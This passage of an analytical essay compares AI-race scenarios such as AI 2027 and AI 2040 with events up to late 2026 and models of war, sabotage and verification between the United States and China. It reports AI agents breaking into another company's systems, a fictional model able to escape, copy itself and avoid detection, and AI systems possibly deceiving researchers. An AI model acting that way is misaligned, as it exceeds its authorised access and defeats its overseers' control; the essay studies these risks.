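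Some critics would rather remove the chips. One reader asked why governments with so much political will would not destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that rivals would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild if the agreement failed. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be insignificant under Plan A and could be powerful in a world where nobody else had any. The reader answered that spies would probably find the project, that chips mostly wear out after about five years, and that a secret AI would have no robot factories or giant data centres to take over. Who is right depends on how much a superintelligence could do without existing industry, which nobody knows.

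A decade may also be too short. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in that time. He thinks a billion expert-level AI systems, working 100 times as fast as people, could plausibly do it in a few years, but people would first have to make sure the systems were not deceiving them. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if the research fails. That is hard to reconcile with AI 2040's argument against Plan S, which is that long pauses fall apart.

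Opponents of regulation make the reverse complaint, that a pause gives up too much. Some have called chip tracking a step towards a global surveillance state, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes. The tracking begins with companies that own thousands of advanced chips, so it would not cover private computers. On growth, Semafor quotes Kokotajlo's reply, "We’re not exactly de-growthers", and the economy in the scenario grows faster than any in history. But that reply depends on AI being as powerful as it is in the scenario. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that if AI would only have produced some useful inventions, slowing it down would delay them for nothing, and Alexander concedes that in that case he is wrong about everything.

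## How the scenarios have fared against events up to December 2026

*AI 2040* opens in 2027, so events cannot yet confirm or refute it. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and describes the next two years almost month by month, which makes it the easiest of these works to check. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for that level of detail, and accepted that a vaguer one would be more likely to come true. A single wrong detail therefore proves little. Two separate questions are more useful: whether AI has advanced at the pace *AI 2027* describes, and whether governments have reacted as it describes.

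### The pace of AI progress

The authors have graded themselves twice. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they found that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, though the individual results varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
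- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025. The authors had expected it to rise from 72 to 85 percent.
- The length of coding task that AI can handle grew almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of the authors' own model. But it grew only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

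The 65 percent is an average across categories, a method chosen to keep compute from dominating. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Averaging by category is reasonable, because how capable AI becomes matters more to the story than how many chips it uses, but the headline figure depends on that choice and is only rough.

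Most of their descriptions of 2025 also held up, including that AI agents would look impressive in demonstrations but often fail. Some of these were easy to get right. They admit, for example, that their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate in August to between 70 and 90 percent and used 75 percent for its own projections. It also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. SWE-bench scores had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount, so part of the apparent improvement may come from leaving out that prediction. The AI Futures Project had published no newer grading by late November.

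The story's intelligence explosion begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. The authors expect growth in compute to slow, which would delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The plot depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, which produces the sudden leads that frighten governments and is also the hardest thing to measure. A study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times in an April 2026 survey, and Kokotajlo estimates 2 times. In the simplest version of his method, the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and a company could do without human programmers once the speedup reaches about 20 times. Starting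 from 2 in August 2026, that takes until about May 2028. Starting from 1.2 takes a year longer, and starting from 4 takes only until September 2027.

Forecasters often overestimated AI benchmark scores in 2025. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected a best score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual best was 81 percent. They also underestimated the revenues of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts.

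### The dispute over the timeline model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, attacks the model behind AI 2027's dates. One part of the model extends a trend in AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. The trend starts at 15 minutes in early 2025. In the version that titotal criticises most, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

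These shrinking intervals (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on) never add up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. Lifland's threshold for a "superhuman coder" was a task that takes a person ten years. An AI that starts at 15 minutes reaches it after about 16 doublings, or 37 months. One that starts at a nanosecond, almost a trillion times shorter, needs about 56 doublings but takes only eight months longer.

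The model's results depend so little on what AI can do today that it is a poor way to learn from today's AI. The 10 percent figure largely determines the result, but every simulation uses the same value, as if it were certain. A second version of the model, in which the doubling time stays constant, has roughly equal weight.

In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project rejects most of the criticism. It argues that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the curve has to reach infinity at some point. This is a good reason to expect growth to accelerate, but it does not explain why each doubling should be 10 percent faster than the last. The Project concedes that its published case for this curve was underdeveloped.

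They also accepted some corrections and paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. Together, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder in this part of the model, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

The model therefore gave weaker support to the story's dates than it first appeared to, but this does not make the dates wrong. Progress since publication is better evidence than either version of the model. It has been slower than in the story, but not by much. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

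### China and the Pentagon in 2026

The authors' percentages cover AI capabilities, money, compute and public opinion but hardly anything governments do, so the claims about governments have to be checked separately.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute | Mid-2026 | Plausible, but poorly measured |
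| The leading Chinese company is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Roughly right |
| Beijing nationalises AI research and sends most new chips to one site | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading American company can resist criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Doubtful |
| Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan over chips | Mid-2026 | Private, so outsiders cannot check |
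| The Pentagon starts contracting directly with the leading company | Late 2026 | Happened in 2025 |
| China steals model weights, and American cyberattacks follow | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Washington rebuffs a Chinese approach about an AI treaty | August 2027 | Not yet due |

Lifland and his co-authors say they have no good sense of how much compute China has, but still consider 12 percent reasonable. The figure is hard to check because it depends partly on smuggled chips, whose owners try to hide them. Kokotajlo and colleagues originally expected China's stock to double in a year to the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips. Of the 1.5 million added, Huawei would make 800,000, China would import 250,000 legally and smugglers would bring in 450,000, almost a third of the increase.

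Chinese models were about four months behind American ones by August, according to an index that combines many benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues suspect the real gap was longer, because a four-month lag would mean China already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they doubt it did.

They call the centralisation of Chinese AI a miss because, though not experts on China, they think they would probably have heard if Beijing had merged its AI projects. But they may have graded it too early. If AI is advancing at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the events of mid-2026 should happen around December, and the theft of weights should move from February to about September 2027. This adjustment assumes that Chinese leaders react to AI's capabilities rather than the date.

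Beijing's public position, by contrast, favors sharing AI. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries. A state gathering its best models and researchers in one guarded compound would have less reason to give models away, though it could do both.

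The story may be too optimistic about security. In it, the leading American company reaches the security level RAND calls SL3, enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders, by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic deserves that rating, although security may be better for model weights alone. If they are right, stealing a model would be easier in reality than in the story, where China needs an insider and fears it will get only one chance. In November, Nvidia's chief executive resigned after reports linked him to an alleged Chinese agent, though the case did not involve model weights. China called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised.

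The Pentagon signed contracts with AI companies earlier than the scenario had predicted. It awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and announced similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI the following month. In the scenario, the government was tied to a single company. The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors judged in February 2026 that the real gap was two months at most. Their variant with competing AIs, in which two companies are only a month behind, fits this better. A close race makes it harder for one company to pause, and it gives a foreign spy several places to steal a comparable model.

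The authors say their largest error was on public opinion. They expected AI to become a more important issue for Americans, but the survey they chose to measure this has shown no change. The error matters for the scenario's politics as well as its score, because public pressure in the story helps force the vote on slowing down.

Dubach graded Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and found the same split between technical and political predictions. Technical trends can be projected from years of data, whereas the decision to nationalise an industry may depend on one leader. Few political predictions can be checked so far, though. *AI 2027* dates only a handful of government actions before 2027, and its main confrontations come later.

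### Drones against data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Seven weeks earlier, the AI Futures Project had published its variant with competing AIs, written by Steven, in which an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates in December 2027. The scenario got the attacker, weapon and region right. But in the scenario the race for AI leads to the strike, which brings the world close to war, whereas the real strike happened after war had already begun.

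Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are weak evidence for MAIM, the idea that states will sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. Amazon rents computing power to banks, shops and governments, so its data centres are an economic target in wartime, much like a port or a refinery. Iran had no AI project of its own in the race to superintelligence, and hitting the Gulf sites would not stop American companies from training models at home. MAIM predicts attacks that respond to a rival's progress in AI and target the project responsible.

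They do support one of its premises, that data centres are vulnerable to weapons much cheaper than the buildings. They also expose a weakness in the *AI 2040* plan to build each rival's data centres abroad, within the other's reach. A third country with its own quarrel could attack those data centres too.

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China do not start sabotaging each other until February 2027. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether events match the scenario, because the first American cyberattacks in the story do little damage and a government has no reason to announce a covert operation that failed.

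The novels and wargames about Taiwan are even harder to score, because the war they depict has not happened. *White Sun War* is set in 2028 and the Mitchell Institute's 2025 game in 2035. The Gulf strikes fit the general expectation in these works that drones would matter. But in the Taiwan games drones mostly fight ships and aircraft, and the designers paid little attention to defending a company's servers. Iran is also a poor stand-in for China, so the war there does little to test estimates of how quickly American forces would run out of missiles in a war over Taiwan. It is an even weaker test of the mass cyberattacks that open *Ghost Fleet* and *2034*.

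### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another company, which hosts AI models and data. In most scenarios of war between AI powers, a government orders the hacking instead. China steals model weights and the United States retaliates, or the reverse.

*AI 2027* comes closest to events in its chapter for January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that this finding shows only what the model can do, not whether it would want to. Real agents broke into another company six months before the fictional test. *AI 2027* was therefore right about the ability and, if anything, dated it too late. But its plot treats security mainly as keeping Chinese spies out of OpenBrain.

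RAND's security levels have a similar gap. They rank attackers from amateurs to the best-resourced states, and Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear where AI agents belong on that scale. They added that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against AI agents.

RAND's Robot Insurgency games prepared players better for such a case, because the attackers in them are AI agents that nobody controls. The players' first problem was their suspicion of China. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, Beijing would have faced the reverse problem of deciding whether to believe an American explanation that no official had ordered the break-in.

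### Washington and Beijing start to talk

Two months later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

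CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. American officials who use the term therefore mean AI in general, including today's systems. A reader who takes it in Aschenbrenner's or Hendrycks's sense would think the two governments were negotiating about something far more advanced.

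US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

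These details determine whether the channel would help in a crisis like July's. If an American company discovered its agents inside a Chinese network, it would first have to tell Washington, Washington would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, and Beijing would then have to believe the report. Still, the agreement meets a need that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games identified.

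Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully, including his remark that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Chinese state media reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control.

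The wording is vague. A person could be "involved" by approving each attack, or just by being able in theory to interrupt one. The wording also leaves unclear whether a single torpedo fired by an underwater drone would count as a major action. In the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* game, the drones could rarely communicate, so a strict reading of the promise would have ruled out much of what they did, while a loose reading would have allowed all of it. None of the public accounts mentions a way for either side to check that the other complies.

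The dialogue has not slowed the race either. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Bessent said that Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *AI 2027* predicted the chip controls and the American refusal to slow down, but not that the two governments would be on such good terms. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the leaders holding hands and hugging at their third meeting of the year, with a fourth expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

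In the story, by contrast, both countries are moving forces around Taiwan by February 2027, and their diplomats make little progress all year. In *AI 2040*, an American president first proposes regulating AI jointly in 2029. In reality, contact between the two countries has started earlier than in either story, but it has produced far less than the agreement in *AI 2040*, which includes inspections and a halt to training.

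The good relations may also depend on who leads each country. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". In the *Intelligence Rising* games, a change of party in the White House usually broke such agreements.

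## Assumptions that decide between war, agreement and dominance

In most stories of an AI race, one country pulls ahead, its rival finds out, and both governments have to respond. Yet the stories end in war, a treaty, American dominance or the death of nearly everyone. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about seven things: how fast a lead grows, whether it brings military dominance, what rivals can see, whether sabotage works, whether leaders fear the AI or each other more, whether anyone can verify an agreement, and what happens to Taiwan's chip factories. Political scientists explained why such assumptions matter long before anyone wrote about a race to superintelligence.

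### Why a rising rival can cause a war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the standard account of why rational governments go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon finds two main reasons why they may fail to settle. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get a better deal. Or they may both prefer a deal to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it, because no higher authority can enforce it. The second reason is called the commitment problem.

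Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 1. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and the war would do 0.15 worth of damage to each. Each expects 0.35 from fighting, so both would do better with an even split. Now suppose that one country's AI is improving so fast that the other's chance of winning will soon fall to 0.1. The stronger country will then expect 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 from a war and will refuse any settlement that gives it less. The declining country fights now because it expects 0.35 from doing so and could get at most 0.25 by waiting.

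The declining country prefers war if the coming fall in its chance of winning is greater than both sides' costs of war added together. Here the fall is 0.4 and the costs are 0.3. An agreement that limits the rival's AI, so that the chance falls only to 0.3, changes the result:

| | No agreement | Agreement limits the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Declining country's chance of winning later | 0.1 | 0.3 |
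| What it expects from fighting now | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Least its rival will accept later | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Most it can get by waiting | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Result | War | Peace possible |

Peace is possible in the second case only because the declining country could get as much as 0.45. If its stronger rival kept everything the two saved by not fighting, the declining country would get 0.15 and would have done better to fight. So an agreement has to settle how the two countries will later divide the gains from peace, as well as how strong each may become. The rising country can also make a concession in advance. In the first case, an irreversible concession worth 0.1 would be just enough to make peace as good as war for the declining country.

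Fearon stresses that a declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have promised not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Even so, Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war alone and thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk one. The historical evidence supports the commitment problem as one cause of war among several, but some AI scenarios assume it plays a larger role.

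### How fast a lead grows and whether it wins wars

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large and rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that look different. Speed matters because a slow decline leaves the rising country time to compensate the declining one. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 took 30 years, the rising country could offer generous terms throughout, and the declining one might prefer those years to a war.

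In an AI race, the speed of progress also determines how much a lead of a given length matters. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, a laboratory six months ahead of its rival has a system about 1.4 times as capable, but if capability doubles every month, the system is 64 times as capable. The same lead could therefore be a commercial advantage at the slower rate and a reason for war at the faster one.

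IAPS argues that chip production and algorithms still have so much room to improve that an intelligence explosion could go very far. Even if that is right, the explosion might not be fast. AI has sped up AI research somewhat so far, but the explosion itself is an assumption.

Most race stories assume that much better AI would win wars. Fearon disputes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that to dominate a nuclear power, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. A first strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. Even without AGI, the target could respond with decoys, hidden weapons, randomly chosen routes or bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities. North Korea's economy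 is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

In the worked example, nuclear weapons make war more destructive. If each side loses 0.3 from fighting instead of 0.15, the declining country expects 0.2 from war and, even if its chance of winning later falls to 0.1, up to 0.4 from waiting, so peace is possible. In the Hot War story, China attacks because its president fears losing the protection of nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right and the president knows it, the main motive for that war disappears.

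Fearon's argument does not apply to two kinds of scenario. The first is an attack on Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in such an attack. The second is the fall of a government without an invasion, as happens to China's in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where AI systems help a coup succeed. Fearon finds it fanciful that AI could persuade a whole population of one view, and expects it to spread distrust instead, but a coup requires persuading far fewer people.

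However, Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same collection that leaders' fear of a disarming first strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were not feasible. Nobody can test the assumption of dominance yet, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that AGI's effect on US–China competition has received comparatively little rigorous study.

### What rivals can see

Some capabilities are useful only while they are secret. Fearon writes that Russia underestimated the Japanese army before the two countries went to war in 1904. Announcing its strength would not have helped Japan, because Russia would not have believed it, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan. A government whose AI had found a way into its rival's networks would have the same problem, because revealing the flaw would let the rival fix it.

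Kreps, a political scientist, therefore thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Greater openness would prevent some wars that start from miscalculation, but it would not solve the commitment problem, because both countries in the worked example have full information and still fight.

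Uncertainty about a coming decline can even prevent war. Suppose the declining country is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5. If it expects the two sides to share the savings from peace equally, war is its better choice only when it thinks the fall is more than 37.5 percent likely. If it expects to get the best possible deal, the threshold is 75 percent.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States. An adversary may doubt that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy the adversary's independence. If the adversary gives each of these a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it puts the overall danger at about 22 percent, below both thresholds. The United States might therefore need to give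 only modest reassurance. But publishing proof of a decisive lead would remove the first two doubts and raise the estimate to 60 percent.

Governments, like anyone else, can test public models and photograph large data centres, but outsiders learn much less about models that companies keep for their own use.

### Whether sabotage can replace war

In the simple model, a declining country can only fight or wait. Sabotage, the basis of MAIM, gives it a third option. Suppose sabotage lowers the country's payoff by 0.05 and, if it works, limits the fall in its chance of winning to 0.2. The country then gets up to 0.40 if sabotage succeeds, compared with 0.35 from war. If sabotage fails and leaves no time for anything else, it gets at most 0.20. Sabotage is therefore better than war only if it works more than three times in four, so a government that expected its cyberattacks to succeed half the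 time would do better to fight.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a peace based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and damage them. It adds that governments could deliberately improve both abilities. It cites as precedents the cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and the Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea, though it had them, was far weaker than the United States. These cases are therefore weak evidence about attacks between the United States and China.

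Sabotage can also prevent agreement if it gives too large an advantage to whoever strikes first. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. If a country has a 0.7 chance of winning the later contest when it sabotages first and a 0.3 chance when it is hit first, the advantage of going first is 0.4, more than the 0.3 the two sides together would lose by fighting. Neither could trust any division of the prize, because one of them would always gain by attacking. Fearon thinks such advantages seldom cause wars alone but narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. MAIM therefore needs attacks that can stop a project without crippling the rival's ability to respond.

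According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), mutual deterrence would slow AI work on both sides, whereas an ordinary race speeds it up. But deterrence also threatens military escalation. The Gulf strikes showed that data centres are vulnerable, but it is still an assumption that one state can keep another's AI project from recovering.

### Whether leaders fear the AI or each other more

Formal models of the AI race focus on this choice. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume two identical countries that both know all the payoffs. Each chooses once between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them builds AGI, and if either hurries, the danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

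The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. A careful country beats a hasty one with probability x, which is less than half. A country that hurries while the other is careful therefore gains an extra (0.5 − x) × (A − B) on average. If this is larger than the shared loss c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each hurries whatever the other does, although both would be better off careful. If c is larger, it is stable for both to be careful, but also for both to hurry, because a country that expects its rival to hurry will hurry too.

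Suppose coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 20 (B) and x is 0.3. The gain from hurrying is then 16. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, both hurry and get 50 each instead of 60. If it lowers the payoff by 25, neither wants to be the first to hurry. This result depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. Abraham and colleagues assume that the loser still benefits from AGI. If coming second instead meant being dominated, with a value of −100, the gain from hurrying would rise to 40 and the dilemma would return even with a danger of 25.

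They also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off and careful work yields more in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that repetition makes rivalry worse. Its model starts as a one-off game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. "Wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes add to the instability. The two could have reason to cooperate only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI.

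The two RAND models differ partly in what the countries can do. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries can only work faster or slower, so a war between them appears as part of the shared cost. Neither country can attack to stop the other, which is the central choice in Fearon's model. Their report can help explain why a race starts but not why a country losing the race would bomb its rival.

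*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In this model, each side can release its AI at any moment, the risk of ruin grows with the speed of release, and the winner takes nearly everything. Both sides take the risk of ruin into account but still release too early, because each counts only its own loss, which is half the total. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the situation a "suicide region", in which both capitals know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first.

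This conclusion depends on how leaders compare defeat with extinction. A leader who thinks they are equally bad will prefer a race with a 50 percent chance of extinction to certain defeat. A leader who thinks extinction is far worse may accept second place. Fear of the AI can also remove the motive for war in Fearon's model, because a leading country that fears its own systems will slow down, so its rival's position will decline less.

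*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats one country as the leader and the other as the laggard, and calculates how damaging a race must be before pausing serves each one's interests. The leader may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In *AI 2027* and Hot War, the laggard asks for a pause and the leader refuses. These accounts are compatible if the laggard wants a pause that binds both sides and will cut corners if it cannot get one. If so, a Chinese offer to pause is not evidence that China will be careful if the United States refuses.

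Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that superintelligence is so dangerous, even to the country that builds it, that both countries would prefer that neither did. If so, the problem is trust, as in Abraham and colleagues' second case. Fearon doubted in 1995 that two states would have much trouble solving such a problem, since they could simply talk. Talking helps less if neither knows how much the other fears the AI, because a government planning to race would also claim to be afraid.

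Evidence on leaders' fears is mixed. Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has slowed its AI programme. The formal models use invented payoffs, so they can show which fears would lead to a race but not which fears leaders have.

### What verification has to achieve

In all of Abraham and colleagues' games, a country that believes its rival will hurry wants to hurry too, so each has to see that the other is keeping its word. In the worked example, inspectors would need to notice only cheating large enough to make the weaker country's chance of winning fall by more than 0.3. If nuclear weapons doubled the cost of war to each side, that limit would rise to 0.6. Under Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence, fairly rough inspections might therefore be enough to prevent war, though they might not stop an unsafe AI project.

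Inspections might have to be much stricter near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows a race during development but makes the final "breakout" less stable. In the later years of *AI 2040*, for example, a hidden project could overtake the open ones.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, and checking compliance with an agreement would mean looking into military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. This could show a system's declared purpose, but in many scenarios the most dangerous system is a civilian company's research model.

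Verification can show what a rival has but not what it will do later. Patell and Guest see two reasons why a promise of restraint is hard to believe. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful, and its leaders may be replaced or change their minds.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the stronger country to destroy its rival's independence. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* and the data centres built within the rival's reach in *AI 2040* are fictional measures with a similar purpose. The more ambitious guarantees depend on technology that does not yet exist. Methods for counting chips are further along, but no agreement between the United States and China uses them.

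In Fearon's model, a rising country may also gain by giving up some of its new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack. In European balance-of-power diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. The leader in AI could similarly share models or limit its own compute, and *AI 2040* recommends that Washington do both.

### Taiwan's chips

Disputed territory can be a source of military power, so giving up a little now may mean having to give up more later. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use any concession to press for more. Powell adds that states can usually avoid war if each concession changes the balance only slightly, but that a sudden jump in power is much more dangerous.

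A change in control of Taiwan's chip factories could produce such a jump, because it would affect most of America's supply of AI chips at once. Building factories elsewhere would make the jump smaller. It might also make war more likely if Washington then cared less about defending the island and Beijing expected less resistance.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. The size of this effect depends on the speed of AI progress. If the United States had five times as much compute as China, and an invasion stopped all American supplies while China's stock continued to double every year, China would need about 28 months to catch up. That is far too slow to matter at the pace of *AI 2027*, but it could matter if the race lasts five years.

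The calculation overstates China's gain because it ignores the damage to Chinese supplies. In Hot War the main factories burn, and China restarted production in only some of the *Intelligence Rising* games that included an invasion. The reliable benefit to China of invading is that it denies chips to the United States, which makes the invasion a form of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists destroying chip supply chains among the most extreme steps a state might take to stop a rival. Either side could therefore target Taiwan if the other seemed likely to keep the factories.

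A war over Taiwan does not depend on any of these assumptions either. In *White Sun War* and the CSIS invasion games, China attacks to take the island itself, and AI mainly affects how the armies fight. American dependence on Taiwanese chips is well documented, but a scenario that makes the chips the cause of the war has to assume that Beijing sees them as a reason to attack.

### The works side by side

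| Work | What a lead brings | What rivals see | Sabotage | Greater fear | Verification | Taiwan | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Superintelligence in months | Much, through spies | Little effect | The rival, in Washington | None that works | Threats | AI kills nearly everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Same | Same | Slows China by up to 40% | The AI, then the rival | Neither side fully trusts it | Threats | American dominance |
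| Hot War | Possible loss of China's deterrent | Much, through spies | Delays China by a month | The rival | Washington rejects it | Invasion | War |
| Multipolar World | Same | Same | Same | The rival, then nuclear war | Auditors after the crisis | Blockade | Agreement and three blocs |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Same as *AI 2027*, but slower under the deal | Much, through inspections | Built into the deal | The AI | Works | No attack | Agreement |
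| *Intelligence Rising* | Victory in the game | Part of rivals' work | Never improves the outcome | Usually the rival | Makes cheating harder | Seized in about a third of recent games | Varies |
| MAIM, by Hendrycks and colleagues | Dominance or disaster | Enough to act | Cheap and effective | Both | Follows from threats | Not central | Armed standoff |
| Evidence by late 2026 | Modest research gains; dominance untested | Public models and large sites | Data centres are vulnerable; lasting delay untested | Talks but no slowdown | Partly designed, not in use | Heavy American dependence | |

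Hot War and Multipolar World are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because they share a history until August 2028 and then diverge because China's president chooses an invasion in one and a blockade in the other. The assumptions make war tempting in both, but a leader's choice decides whether it happens. Fearon's model has the same limit in practice, since it shows when a rational government would prefer war, but real governments also make mistakes, lose their nerve or wait too long.

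Comparing *AI 2027* with *AI 2040* is harder because several assumptions change together. Washington becomes more afraid of AI, accepts inspections and finds that they work. *AI 2040* nearly separates these changes in Plan C, where the president also wants a deal but the talks fail over inspections. So in *AI 2040*, a deal takes more than an American president who fears AI enough to negotiate.

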